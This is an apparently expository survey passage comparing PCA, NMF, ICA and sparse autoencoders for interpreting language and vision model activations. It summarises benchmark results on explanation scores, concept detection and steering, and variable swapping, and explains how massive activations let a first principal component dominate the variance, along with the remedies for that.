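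Even on suitable data, several NMF solutions can fit equally well. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) on three image patches. NMF with two components can use the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), with the third patch being half of each. It can also use (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are just the two neurons. Both solutions are non-negative and reproduce the activations exactly, but people would label their components differently.

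The usual NMF algorithm alternates between solving for the scores with the directions fixed and solving for the directions with the scores fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, so the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. In practice NMF seems fairly stable. In the repeated extractions by Fel and colleagues, the instability measure was 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA. This suggests that small changes in the data have little effect on the solution, but it doesn't establish that the solution is unique. The scikit-learn implementation of NMF starts from an SVD of the data, and similar starting points can lead to the same solution each time even if others fit equally well. Running NMF from several random starts would be a better check of uniqueness.

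Scoring a new image takes more work with NMF than with PCA, because NMF requires solving a small optimisation problem to find the best non-negative scores for the fixed directions. Fel, Picard and colleagues warn against multiplying by a pseudo-inverse instead, the standard method for ordinary least squares, because it ignores the non-negativity constraint.

Finally, the user has to choose the number of components. Zhang and colleagues propose setting a fidelity target and using as many components as needed to meet it. This guards against leaving out too much of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't measure readability, and their participants saw only components from a ten-component factorisation. CRAFT's recursion makes the initial choice less critical, since a user can split a component that turns out to be too broad. It doesn't help when one concept is spread over several components,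 and someone still has to inspect each component to decide whether to split it.

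## Automated scores and benchmarks on language models and other recent networks

Human studies cover only a few dozen components per network, while an SAE trained on one layer of a language model can have tens of thousands of features. Researchers therefore use a language model to label the components, or test them on tasks with known answers. PCA does badly on most of these tests, though several of them compare it with methods that use far more directions.

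### The explanation scores of 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAE features with principal components, ICA components, single coordinates and random directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They scored each direction in four steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the direction's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
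2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask what the direction responds to. One answer was "legal terms and court case references".
3. Give GPT-3.5 this explanation and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random, and ask it to guess the activation on each of the 640 tokens.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. This is the score.

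Even SAE features often scored poorly. The first five from one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 (the last is the legal feature). But on average, SAE features beat every alternative in the early layers of the residual stream. ICA was the best alternative and matched them in layer 4. By the final layer, the SAE's advantage had almost disappeared.

In a preliminary run on an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, PCA and ICA directions were on average no more interpretable than individual neurons. About the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, but the later ones were not noticeably better than neurons. Theory predicts roughly this pattern, because the leading components usually have the most widely separated variances. The average overstates PCA's interpretability, because the researchers scored only the first 40 to 150 directions of each method, which for PCA are the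 ones with the greatest variance.

Variance was a poor predictor of interpretability. Across SAE features from dictionaries of many sizes, the explanation score had a correlation of 0.02 with the variance of a feature's activations and roughly 0.2 with their skewness and kurtosis. The latter correlations are also weak, but they suggest that scores tend to be slightly higher for features with heavy-tailed activations, the kind ICA looks for.

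Mixing high-activation and random fragments can also inflate the scores of some residual-stream coordinates, because they stay high throughout a fragment, for example where the text consists largely of numbers. Suppose such a coordinate averages 2 on its top fragments and 0 on random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Guessing 2 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for every token in the random ones gives a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, but explains none of the variation from token to token within a fragment. In the preliminary run, single residual-stream coordinates scored as well as SAE features on the mixture, but worse on the top fragments alone and on the random fragments alone.

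### ICA with a better fitting procedure

The weak results for ICA may reflect the software more than the method. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard scikit-learn routine and, because it converged slowly, ran it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations. Liu and Han found that such routines often fail on language models. Activations at a few token positions have very large norms, which distort the whitening step. The usual stopping rule also requires every component to converge, so a few that keep oscillating can cause a whole layer to be rejected.

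Their procedure divides each activation vector by its norm and accepts a layer once 95% of its components have settled. If even that fails, it halves the number of components and tries again. They tested the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and the table gives the number of layers that passed:

| Activation vectors | All settled, raw | All settled, normalised | 95% settled, raw | 95% settled, normalised |
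|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Normalising helped ICA converge at every sample size except 100,000 vectors. But convergence doesn't prove that the solution is good. ICA converged on nine layers with 1,000 vectors, which is not many more than the model's 768 coordinates and too few to expect a reliable result.

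Liu and Han then used a million activations per layer to compare ICA with PCA and public SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The public SAEs required far more training. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, a collection for the Gemma 2 models, took 4 to 16 billion training tokens.

#### Sparse probing and probe perturbation

Sparse probing measures how well a few components predict a known concept, such as whether a news article is about world affairs. It ranks all components by how much their average scores differ between articles with and without the concept, keeps the top k, and trains a linear classifier on those alone. Across eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA.

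This is probably the clearest evidence against PCA's choice of axes. ICA starts from the principal components, rescales them and rotates them. If it keeps all of them, the two sets of scores contain the same information, apart from any effect of the row normalisation, so a classifier using every component could do equally well with either. The gap appears when the classifier may use only a few. Liu and Han split every PCA and ICA component into a positive and a negative half and let the classifier choose between them, so signs can't explain the gap. The split also removes the disadvantage PCA had in the human matching test, where participants saw only the positive end.

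Their other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the N components most associated with one class and measures how much this harms the classifiers for that class and for other classes. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or medium, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it at larger N. An ICA basis has at most as many components as the layer has coordinates, so a large N is a much bigger share of an ICA basis than of an SAE. Liu and Han left PCA out of this test, and they warn that its results can depend heavily on the settings.

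#### A human audit without a control group

Liu and Han also asked experts to label 150 randomly chosen ICA components, 50 per model. The experts labelled 142 and were highly confident about 127. A second expert then checked each of those 127 by writing sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. For example, a component labelled as gaming language responded strongly to advice about saving an ability for a fight, but hardly at all to a sentence of the same form about a dinner party. The second expert judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported.

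Testing labels on new sentences gives better evidence than the experts' confidence alone. The audit shows that ICA components are often readable, but it had no principal components or SAE features for comparison, so it can't show that they are more readable than either. The sample also included only components that had converged, and the experts labelled only the dominant end of each.

Many of the readable components were also simple, and the experts classed 54 of the 150 as responding mainly to particular words. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens it takes for a component to reach its usual prominence. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 in the three models. ICA therefore favours directions that respond to a word or a short phrase, which are also the easiest for a language model to explain from a few examples. This bias towards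 local patterns may account for some of the link between kurtosis and explanation scores.

### Detecting and steering toward a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether a single direction can both detect a concept and make a model write about it. They used 500 concepts and two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5.

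The steering test added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Direction | Detection | Steering |
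|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means of texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on normalised differences between pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on steering, far above any direction in the table. The methods also rank differently on detection and steering. The linear classifier detected concepts almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA, so a method that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well.

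Barez and colleagues take these results as a sign that PCA's assumptions fit neural activations badly. They may be right, but AxBench is weak evidence for this, because the PCA in the table is only PC1 of the tokens in the texts that express each concept, not a decomposition of the layer. PC1 is the direction along which those texts vary most, and there is no particular reason for it to be the concept they share. Wu and colleagues report no significant difference when they also included the other texts, but even then PC1 would match the concept only if the concept caused more variation than anything else.

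The SAE rows show that detection depends heavily on which direction is chosen. With the same dictionary, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used the training texts to choose the feature. PCA had only one candidate per concept, so they could not choose its direction this way. The detection task may also have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

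Linear artificial tomography, in the fourth row of the table, is relevant to robust PCA. It pairs activation vectors at random, subtracts one from the other, scales each difference to length 1 and runs PCA on the scaled differences. Without the scaling, the differences would have twice the covariance matrix of the original vectors and hence the same principal components. With the scaling, the method closely resembles spherical PCA, which gives extreme vectors no extra weight. Linear artificial tomography detected concepts better than ordinary PCA in all four layers and steered better in three. Limiting the influence of extreme vectors probably accounts for much of that gain, but the gain is small compared with the gap between linear artificial tomography and the difference between means.

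The low steering scores for SAEs are disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labels from Stack Exchange forums and AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 9B to argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### Finding the variables in a computation

A component that is hard to name can still help locate something the model computes. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025), tests whether components store a value from a hypothesized step in the model's computation. For example, suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and some set of components stores the carry. Replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

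To choose the components, the researchers trained a mask that switches each one on or off so as to make the predictions come true. They did this for the plain coordinates of the residual stream, for principal components and for public SAE features. They also tried distributed alignment search, which uses the same hypothesis to learn new directions. The table averages their results over layers, over the variables in each task, and over the models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1:

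| Task | Coordinates | PCA | SAE | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (easy science questions) | 74.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 | 81.5 |
| MCQA (simple multiple choice) | 74.8 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 85.8 |
| RAVEL (facts about cities) | 58.7 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 65.0 |

PCA was well ahead of the SAEs on ARC, well behind on MCQA and slightly behind on RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA failed on MCQA because the task has only about 100 examples. A centred matrix with 100 rows has at most 99 components with any variance, while these models have thousands of coordinates. The SAEs avoided this limit because their developers had already trained them on a huge amount of other text. With enough data, PCA can be the better choice for this purpose, but neither method generally improved on the plain coordinates, which require no extra computation.

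No method did well on the carry. The models may add numbers without using a carry, or they may represent it in a form that no set of directions captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear functions brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. PCA, ICA and SAE directions would all miss a variable stored non-linearly.

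An earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues favoured SAEs over PCA. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to predict the recipient's name. In one layer of Pythia-410M, they swapped in activations from a sentence with a different recipient, one SAE feature or principal component at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for that sentence. Swapping SAE features brought the predictions equally close with fewer swaps and smaller changes to the activations than swapping principal components.

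Cunningham and colleagues counted how few components are enough, so a method scores worse if it spreads one variable over many components. The mask in the benchmark, however, can select many components at once, so PCA can score well even if each component is a mixture that nobody could label. SAEs are weak in such tests for a different reason, which is that they never reconstruct the activations perfectly. In the 2023 experiment, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many features the researchers swapped.

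### Vision features and maps of the Earth

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared several decompositions of the final layer of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, in *DUNE*. Their own method splits each neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original. They took the activations before the activation function, so some values are negative. Plain NMF requires non-negative values, so they used semi-NMF instead.

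The researchers measured readability in three ways. Three vision-language models judged whether the top images for a component belong together, and the researchers used these verdicts to rank 12 methods. A coherence score measures how similar those images are in an image model's internal representation. For the prediction score, the researchers assigned each component a single concept and measured how well that concept predicts the component's activation on all images, including those where the activation is weak.

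| Method | Judges' rank | Coherence | Prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% |
| PCA | 5 | 33.0 | 14.5 | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57% |
| TopK SAE | 8 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 89% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 3 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90% |
| DUNE | 2 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% |

PCA improved on neurons in the judges' ranking and on the prediction score, but not on the coherence score. Of the seven kinds of SAE in the study, PCA beat five in the judges' ranking but lost to five on each of the other two measures. The judges ranked semi-NMF first, even though it left 43% of the variance unexplained. As with NMF and PCA on image classifiers, the most readable components were not the most complete.

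The methods compared also had very different numbers of directions available. Most could use 6,144, eight times the layer's 768 coordinates, while PCA had 192. Bağcı and colleagues also tried PCA with 384 and 768 components and kept 192 because it worked best, which fits the 2023 finding that the leading components are the interpretable ones.

#### Checking components against known maps

A component can be scored without judges if it can be compared with a map of what is really there. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied models that turn a year of satellite data into a vector for every 10-metre square of land. One of them, AlphaEarth, produces 64 numbers per square. The researchers compared each component with published maps of forests, cropland, water, buildings and other features, which they sorted into 20 groups of concepts.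 A component matched a group if its score separated at least one class in that group from everything else with an AUROC of at least 0.65, whether high or low scores indicated the class.

The median coordinate matched 12 of the 20 groups and the median principal component matched nine, so PCA reduced the mixing only a little. Of the 672 SAE features that separated any class better than chance, 88% matched at most one group.

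That last figure is less impressive than it looks, since 80% of the features matched no group and 8% matched exactly one. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of the squares in a class and nowhere else. A square from the class outranks an outside square with probability p and ties with it otherwise, so the AUROC is p + (1 − p)/2. Reaching 0.65 requires p to be at least 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of squares, so most features are too rare to match anything.

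Benson and colleagues confirmed this with a control in which they fixed the SAE's directions at random and trained only the encoder, which sets how strongly each direction is active. Here, 89% of the features matched at most one group. The low number of matches therefore comes from sparsity, and training the directions does not contribute.

The learned directions matter for reconstruction. With 16 active features per square, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, the version with random directions left 22%, and the first 16 principal components left 30%. The comparison with PCA is only partly matched, because PCA uses the same 16 directions for every square, while an SAE uses 16 selected separately for each square from 1,024. All 64 principal components would reconstruct the vectors perfectly.

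The SAE features also varied over much shorter distances. For the median feature, the correlation between the activations at two places fell to 1/e (about 0.37) when the places were 20 to 33 km apart. This distance was 200 to 270 km for PCA, ICA and NMF components, and 1,240 km for the coordinates. The SAE with random directions gave about the same result as the trained ones, so this difference too comes from sparsity.

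Benson and colleagues found that the leading SAE features were in effect pieces of the leading principal components, each active in only one region of the world. This suggests that the methods differ less than one would infer from their scores. PCA finds a broad gradient, and an SAE cuts it into regions. Which is more interpretable depends on what the user wants to know. The SAE features were more specific, but they were not better detectors. When the researchers picked the most specific match for each concept group, the SAE features separated their own group with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for coordinates.

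### Untrained networks and unequal dictionaries

On language models too, SAEs with random directions can score nearly as well as trained ones. Benson and colleagues also cite the more troubling finding that SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights scored about as well as SAEs fitted to trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so a high score can't be evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

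A likely explanation is that even a random network gives each word its own vector and passes it on from layer to layer. A direction that responds to "Thursday" is easy to explain, so it gets a high explanation score whether or not the network has been trained. ICA and SAE results are especially open to this objection because directions that respond to single words are common in them. Scoring an untrained copy of the network in the same way would show how much of the score comes from the input alone. Cunningham and colleagues used random directions as a baseline, and their SAE features scored clearly higher in early layers, but random directions in a trained network are a different control from an untrained network.

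The other recurring weakness is the number of directions. A method with thousands of candidates has more chances to contain a good match for any given concept, and the tests differ widely in how many they allow:

| Test | What earns a high score | Directions for PCA and SAE | PCA compared with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score, Cunningham and colleagues | a short description predicts the activations | 512 and 1,024 | lower |
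| Concept detection, Wu and colleagues | one direction separates two sets of texts | 1 and about 16,000 | slightly lower |
| Variable swapping, Mueller and colleagues | a chosen set of components carries a variable | at most one per coordinate, and a large public dictionary | higher on one task, lower on two |
| Judges' ranking, Bağcı and colleagues | the top images belong together | 192 and 6,144 | above five of seven SAEs |
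| Map matching, Benson and colleagues | a component matches few concepts | 64 and 1,024 | less specific |

PCA does best on tests that examine only its leading components or use several components together, and worst on tests where one component, or very few, must represent a concept.

Dictionary size probably isn't the main reason for that. Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs with fewer features than the layer has coordinates. These features got explanation scores similar to those of larger dictionaries, though the smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Liu and Han tested small dictionaries on sparse probing at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs whose first features must reconstruct the activations on their own, and these scored below ICA. ICA also scored above PCA in the same test, which size can't explain because ICA has no more directions than PCA.

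## Activation statistics: how a few extreme tokens take over the first component

PCA did best in automated tests of only its leading components. But in the middle layers of a language model, the first component often reflects a small group of extreme tokens. It can then explain almost all of the variance while carrying almost no information about the text's meaning.

### One token in a thousand

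Take 1,000 tokens and 100 coordinates whose values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The total variance is 100, and no direction stands out. Now give a single token the value 1,000 in the first coordinate.

The mean of that coordinate rises to about 1 and its variance to about 1,000, because a squared value of 1,000,000 averaged over 1,000 tokens adds 1,000. The total variance is about 1,099, so this one coordinate accounts for 91% of it, and PC1 points almost exactly along it. The extreme token has a PC1 score of about 999, while the others score within a few units of −1. If someone labels PC1 from its ten top-scoring tokens, only the extreme token defines the component, and the other nine are there by chance.

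A single value of size a among n tokens adds roughly a²/n to the variance, so its contribution shrinks as more text is collected. In a million tokens, a single value of 1,000 adds about 1. But a value that recurs on a fixed share p of tokens adds p(1 − p)a², however much text there is. For example, if the first token of every 128-token passage has the value 1,000, it adds about 7,750.

### Massive activations in trained models

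Extreme values like this recur in trained language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first noticing, in 2021, that certain coordinates of GPT-2 reach extreme values. Researchers now call these values massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appear only in intermediate layers, on a few tokens and in a few coordinates. Those coordinates spike together, in almost fixed ratios.

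Sun and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 2 7B. An early MLP writes the extreme values into the residual stream. Later layers add contributions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values persist until an MLP near the end nearly cancels them by adding almost the same values with the opposite sign. The early MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's alignment with one particular direction. That direction is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they spike together. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an approximation behind this kind of explanation holds in only a few models, and finds instead that a single coordinate of the MLP's input acts as a switch.

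Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect PCA in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1 explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 score correlated above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector, so PC1 in that model measures little more than length.

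The first principal component (PC1) comes to dominate the variance as a result of training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 5% of the variance of the token embeddings, 21% after the second layer and 93% after the fourth. In untrained copies of the same network, it explains between 3.7% and 5% in every layer.

Delisle and Tan then refitted PCA without the first token of each passage, and again without any special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. The table gives the percentage of variance that PC1 explains:

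| Model | All tokens | Without first tokens | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of PC1's dominance comes from the first token. In Pythia and Qwen, other tokens have extreme values too. PC1's share of the variance also depends on whether the tokeniser adds a start marker. When the marker was left out of Llama's input, PC1 explained 91% of the variance even with the first token excluded from the analysis, so the extreme values had evidently appeared in other tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the marker reduced PC1's share to 9% with every token included.

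Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, PC1 explained 96% of the variance across image patches, compared with 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens that the network can use instead of background patches to store intermediate results.

### How a high score hides a large error

When PC1 dominates, a method can score almost perfectly on variance explained by reconstructing PC1 and little else. Let w be PC1's share of the total variance. Directions outside PC1 are perpendicular to it, so the squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, and the fraction of variance unexplained splits the same way:

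FVU (total) = w × FVU (along PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU (outside PC1)

In the sparse autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting that term to zero gives

FVU (outside PC1) ≈ FVU (total) / (1 − w)

In the 1,000-token example, w is 0.91, so the factor 1/(1 − w) is about 11. PCA with one component leaves 9% of the total variance unexplained, which looks small but is 100% of the variance outside PC1.

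For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. An SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. For GPT-2 the factor is 32, and leaving 0.4% of the total variance unexplained corresponds to leaving 14% unexplained outside PC1. For Gemma-2-9B the factor is only 3.3. The formula matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%.

The same arithmetic affects anyone who chooses the number of principal components by a variance target. In at least six of the ten models, a 90% target would keep only PC1.

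This affects some published SAEs more than others. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the error outside PC1 was 92 to 220 times the reported error in the early and middle layers tested. Its developers had excluded the extreme tokens from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the evaluation, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

### PCA and sparse autoencoders on the remaining variance

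Once PC1 is set aside, PCA and SAEs can compete on the rest. Delisle and Tan allowed each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the 64 components after PC1 for every token. Adaptive PCA picked the 64 components with the largest squared scores separately for each token, as an SAE does with its features. They also trained a second SAE on activations with PC1 subtracted, and added PC1 back to its output. The table gives the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each method left unexplained:

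| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Pythia-70M | 33.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9 | 30.4 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0 | 52.8 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5 | 63.9 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 58.5 | 24.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 21.2 |
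| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2 | 43.5 | 21.0 | 20.8 |

Adaptive PCA, which chooses different directions for each token, closes between 23% and 57% of the reconstruction gap between fixed PCA and the standard SAE, depending on the model. The rest must come from the SAE's directions, which are fitted to sparse use and outnumber the coordinates four to one. This comparison is fairer than most between PCA and SAEs, but it measures reconstruction, not whether anyone can name the directions.

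Robust PCA assumes that the activations have low rank once their outliers are removed. In the fixed PCA column, 64 components after PC1 leave between a third and three-quarters of the remaining variance unexplained. So even without PC1, these models' activations have a far higher rank than PCP's recovery guarantee allows.

### Features that change between training runs

Massive activations also make SAE features unreliable. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole, although one would expect the most important features to recur most often.

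| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, trained without PC1 | All features shared, standard | All features shared, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

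Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can store a signal of size a along v in one feature that points along v, or in two features, ½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u, each with activation a, because the u parts cancel. Another training run can use a different u, so the two runs have no features in common. Removing one feature of the pair leaves an uncancelled error of 0.87a along u. Because a is very large on the extreme tokens, this error does a lot of damage, and the feature ranks as important. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1 caused 88 to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole feature.

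TopK autoencoders limit how many features are active but not how strongly, so they do not favor the single feature. A penalty on the sum of activations does, because the pair needs a total activation of 2a and the single feature needs only a. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised sharing between runs among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. However, most of the top 50 still pointed partly along PC1, so the penalty mainly made the runs split PC1 in the same way.

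PCA has the advantage here because it puts this signal in one well-defined direction, and subtracting that direction is enough. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised sharing from 4% to 86%, while removing 2 to 50 components raised it to between 74% and 90%.

Whether the repaired features are easier to interpret depends on the model. Delisle and Tan scored features by how well an automated explanation predicted where they were active. For the 100 most important features, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking but worked 37.5% of the time with features trained without PC1. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it worked about 64% of the time either way.

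In these layers, PC1 has the most variance but carries almost no information about a text's meaning, as measured by classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topic. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and classifiers using PC1 alone did about as well as guessing.

### Cheap remedies compared with principal component pursuit

Several simple steps can stop extreme tokens from dominating PCA. They suit different kinds of outliers and lose different information:

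| Remedy | Outliers it handles | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop known tokens | extreme values at predictable positions | those tokens |
| Drop tokens with large norms | extreme rows at any position | those tokens |
| Remove PC1 | outliers that share one direction | ordinary variation along that direction, on every token |
| Normalise each row | rows with large norms | the length of every activation vector |
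| Cap extreme values | extreme values in a few coordinates | differences in size above the cap |
| PCP | scattered extreme entries at unknown positions | rare or narrow features that land in S |

Dropping the first token has almost no downside and works for GPT-2 and Llama, as long as Llama's input has its start marker. Removing tokens above a norm threshold is more general. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm all removed the same share of tokens in that layer, but in a later layer the highest threshold removed nothing and left PC1 at 75%.

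Components fitted without the extreme tokens do not reliably describe those tokens. A GPT-2 autoencoder trained on filtered data matched the other autoencoders on ordinary tokens, but its squared error on all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance, far worse than if it had always predicted the mean.

Removing PC1 keeps every token, and in PCA it takes no extra computation because the later components stay the same. In the 1,000-token example, it also discards the first coordinate's ordinary values on the other 999 tokens, which is a small loss when there are many coordinates. Removing PC1 makes sense only if it is the outlier direction. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains 11% of the variance, 96% of the top SAE features already recurred, and removing PC1 didn't increase that share.

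Normalising divides each row by its norm, as Liu and Han do before running ICA. Spherical PCA does much the same after subtracting a robust centre. In the 1,000-token example, normalising cuts the first coordinate's share from 91% to about 1.1%, close to the 1% it had before the change. But it also scales down all the other features of a token with one very strong feature, so the scores can no longer be used to compare absolute strength between tokens.

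Capping is the easiest remedy to get wrong, because outliers inflate the standard deviation used to set the cap. In the example, the outlier raises the first coordinate's standard deviation to about 32, so a cap at three standard deviations from the mean is near 96. This cap reduces the coordinate's variance from 1,000 to about 10, but every other coordinate has a variance of 1, so PC1 still points at the same token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 1.9% of tokens have extreme norms. If their extreme values were all equal, the same capping rule would reduce the outlier variance by a factor of five to six, and PC1 would still explain more than 99% of the variance. A cap based on the median absolute deviation avoids the problem in a residual stream, but it fails for ReLU neurons that are usually off.

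In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) checked two measures of how widely activation variance spreads over components. In the last layer of eight models, they capped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations, and the ranking of the models did not change. But the highest-variance coordinate there held only about 9% of the variance on average. The check didn't cover the middle layers, where they measured essentially all the variance in one direction in all eight models.

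PCP needs no list of tokens or coordinates, and it can remove an extreme value while leaving the rest of that token's row in L. By the rule for a lone block of entries, massive activations should go to S because they involve only a few coordinates. About 1.4% of tokens have extreme norms in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so PCP would send their extreme values to S if those values involve fewer than about 71, 53 and 35 coordinates respectively.

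That estimate is for a block on its own, and PCP's guarantee doesn't cover extreme values that recur in the same coordinates. The ratios between these values are almost fixed, so they are nearly rank one as well as sparse, which makes the split into L and S ambiguous. Outlier pursuit can handle repeated coordinates, but all three models have more extreme tokens than its guarantee allows, even at rank 10.

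For massive activations, a norm threshold or removing PC1 seems a better first step than PCP. Both are quick, and the tokens they affect are easy to identify. PCP has a clearer advantage when extreme entries are scattered over many tokens and coordinates, whereas massive activations are concentrated in a few.

### Outliers that the model uses

Candès and colleagues describe the entries of S as errors or corruption, which is accurate for a faulty camera pixel. In a neural network, the description only reflects how a value compares with the rest of the matrix, and the network may still need that value.

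The network often depends on PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 score with the average score while the model was running, which raised the prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.02 in every model tested. When they instead used the average PC1 score for each position in the text, Llama's loss returned to 2.60 and GPT-2's nearly recovered, but Qwen's fell only to 4.44. Llama and GPT-2 evidently need a large value on the first token, but it doesn't have to vary with the text.

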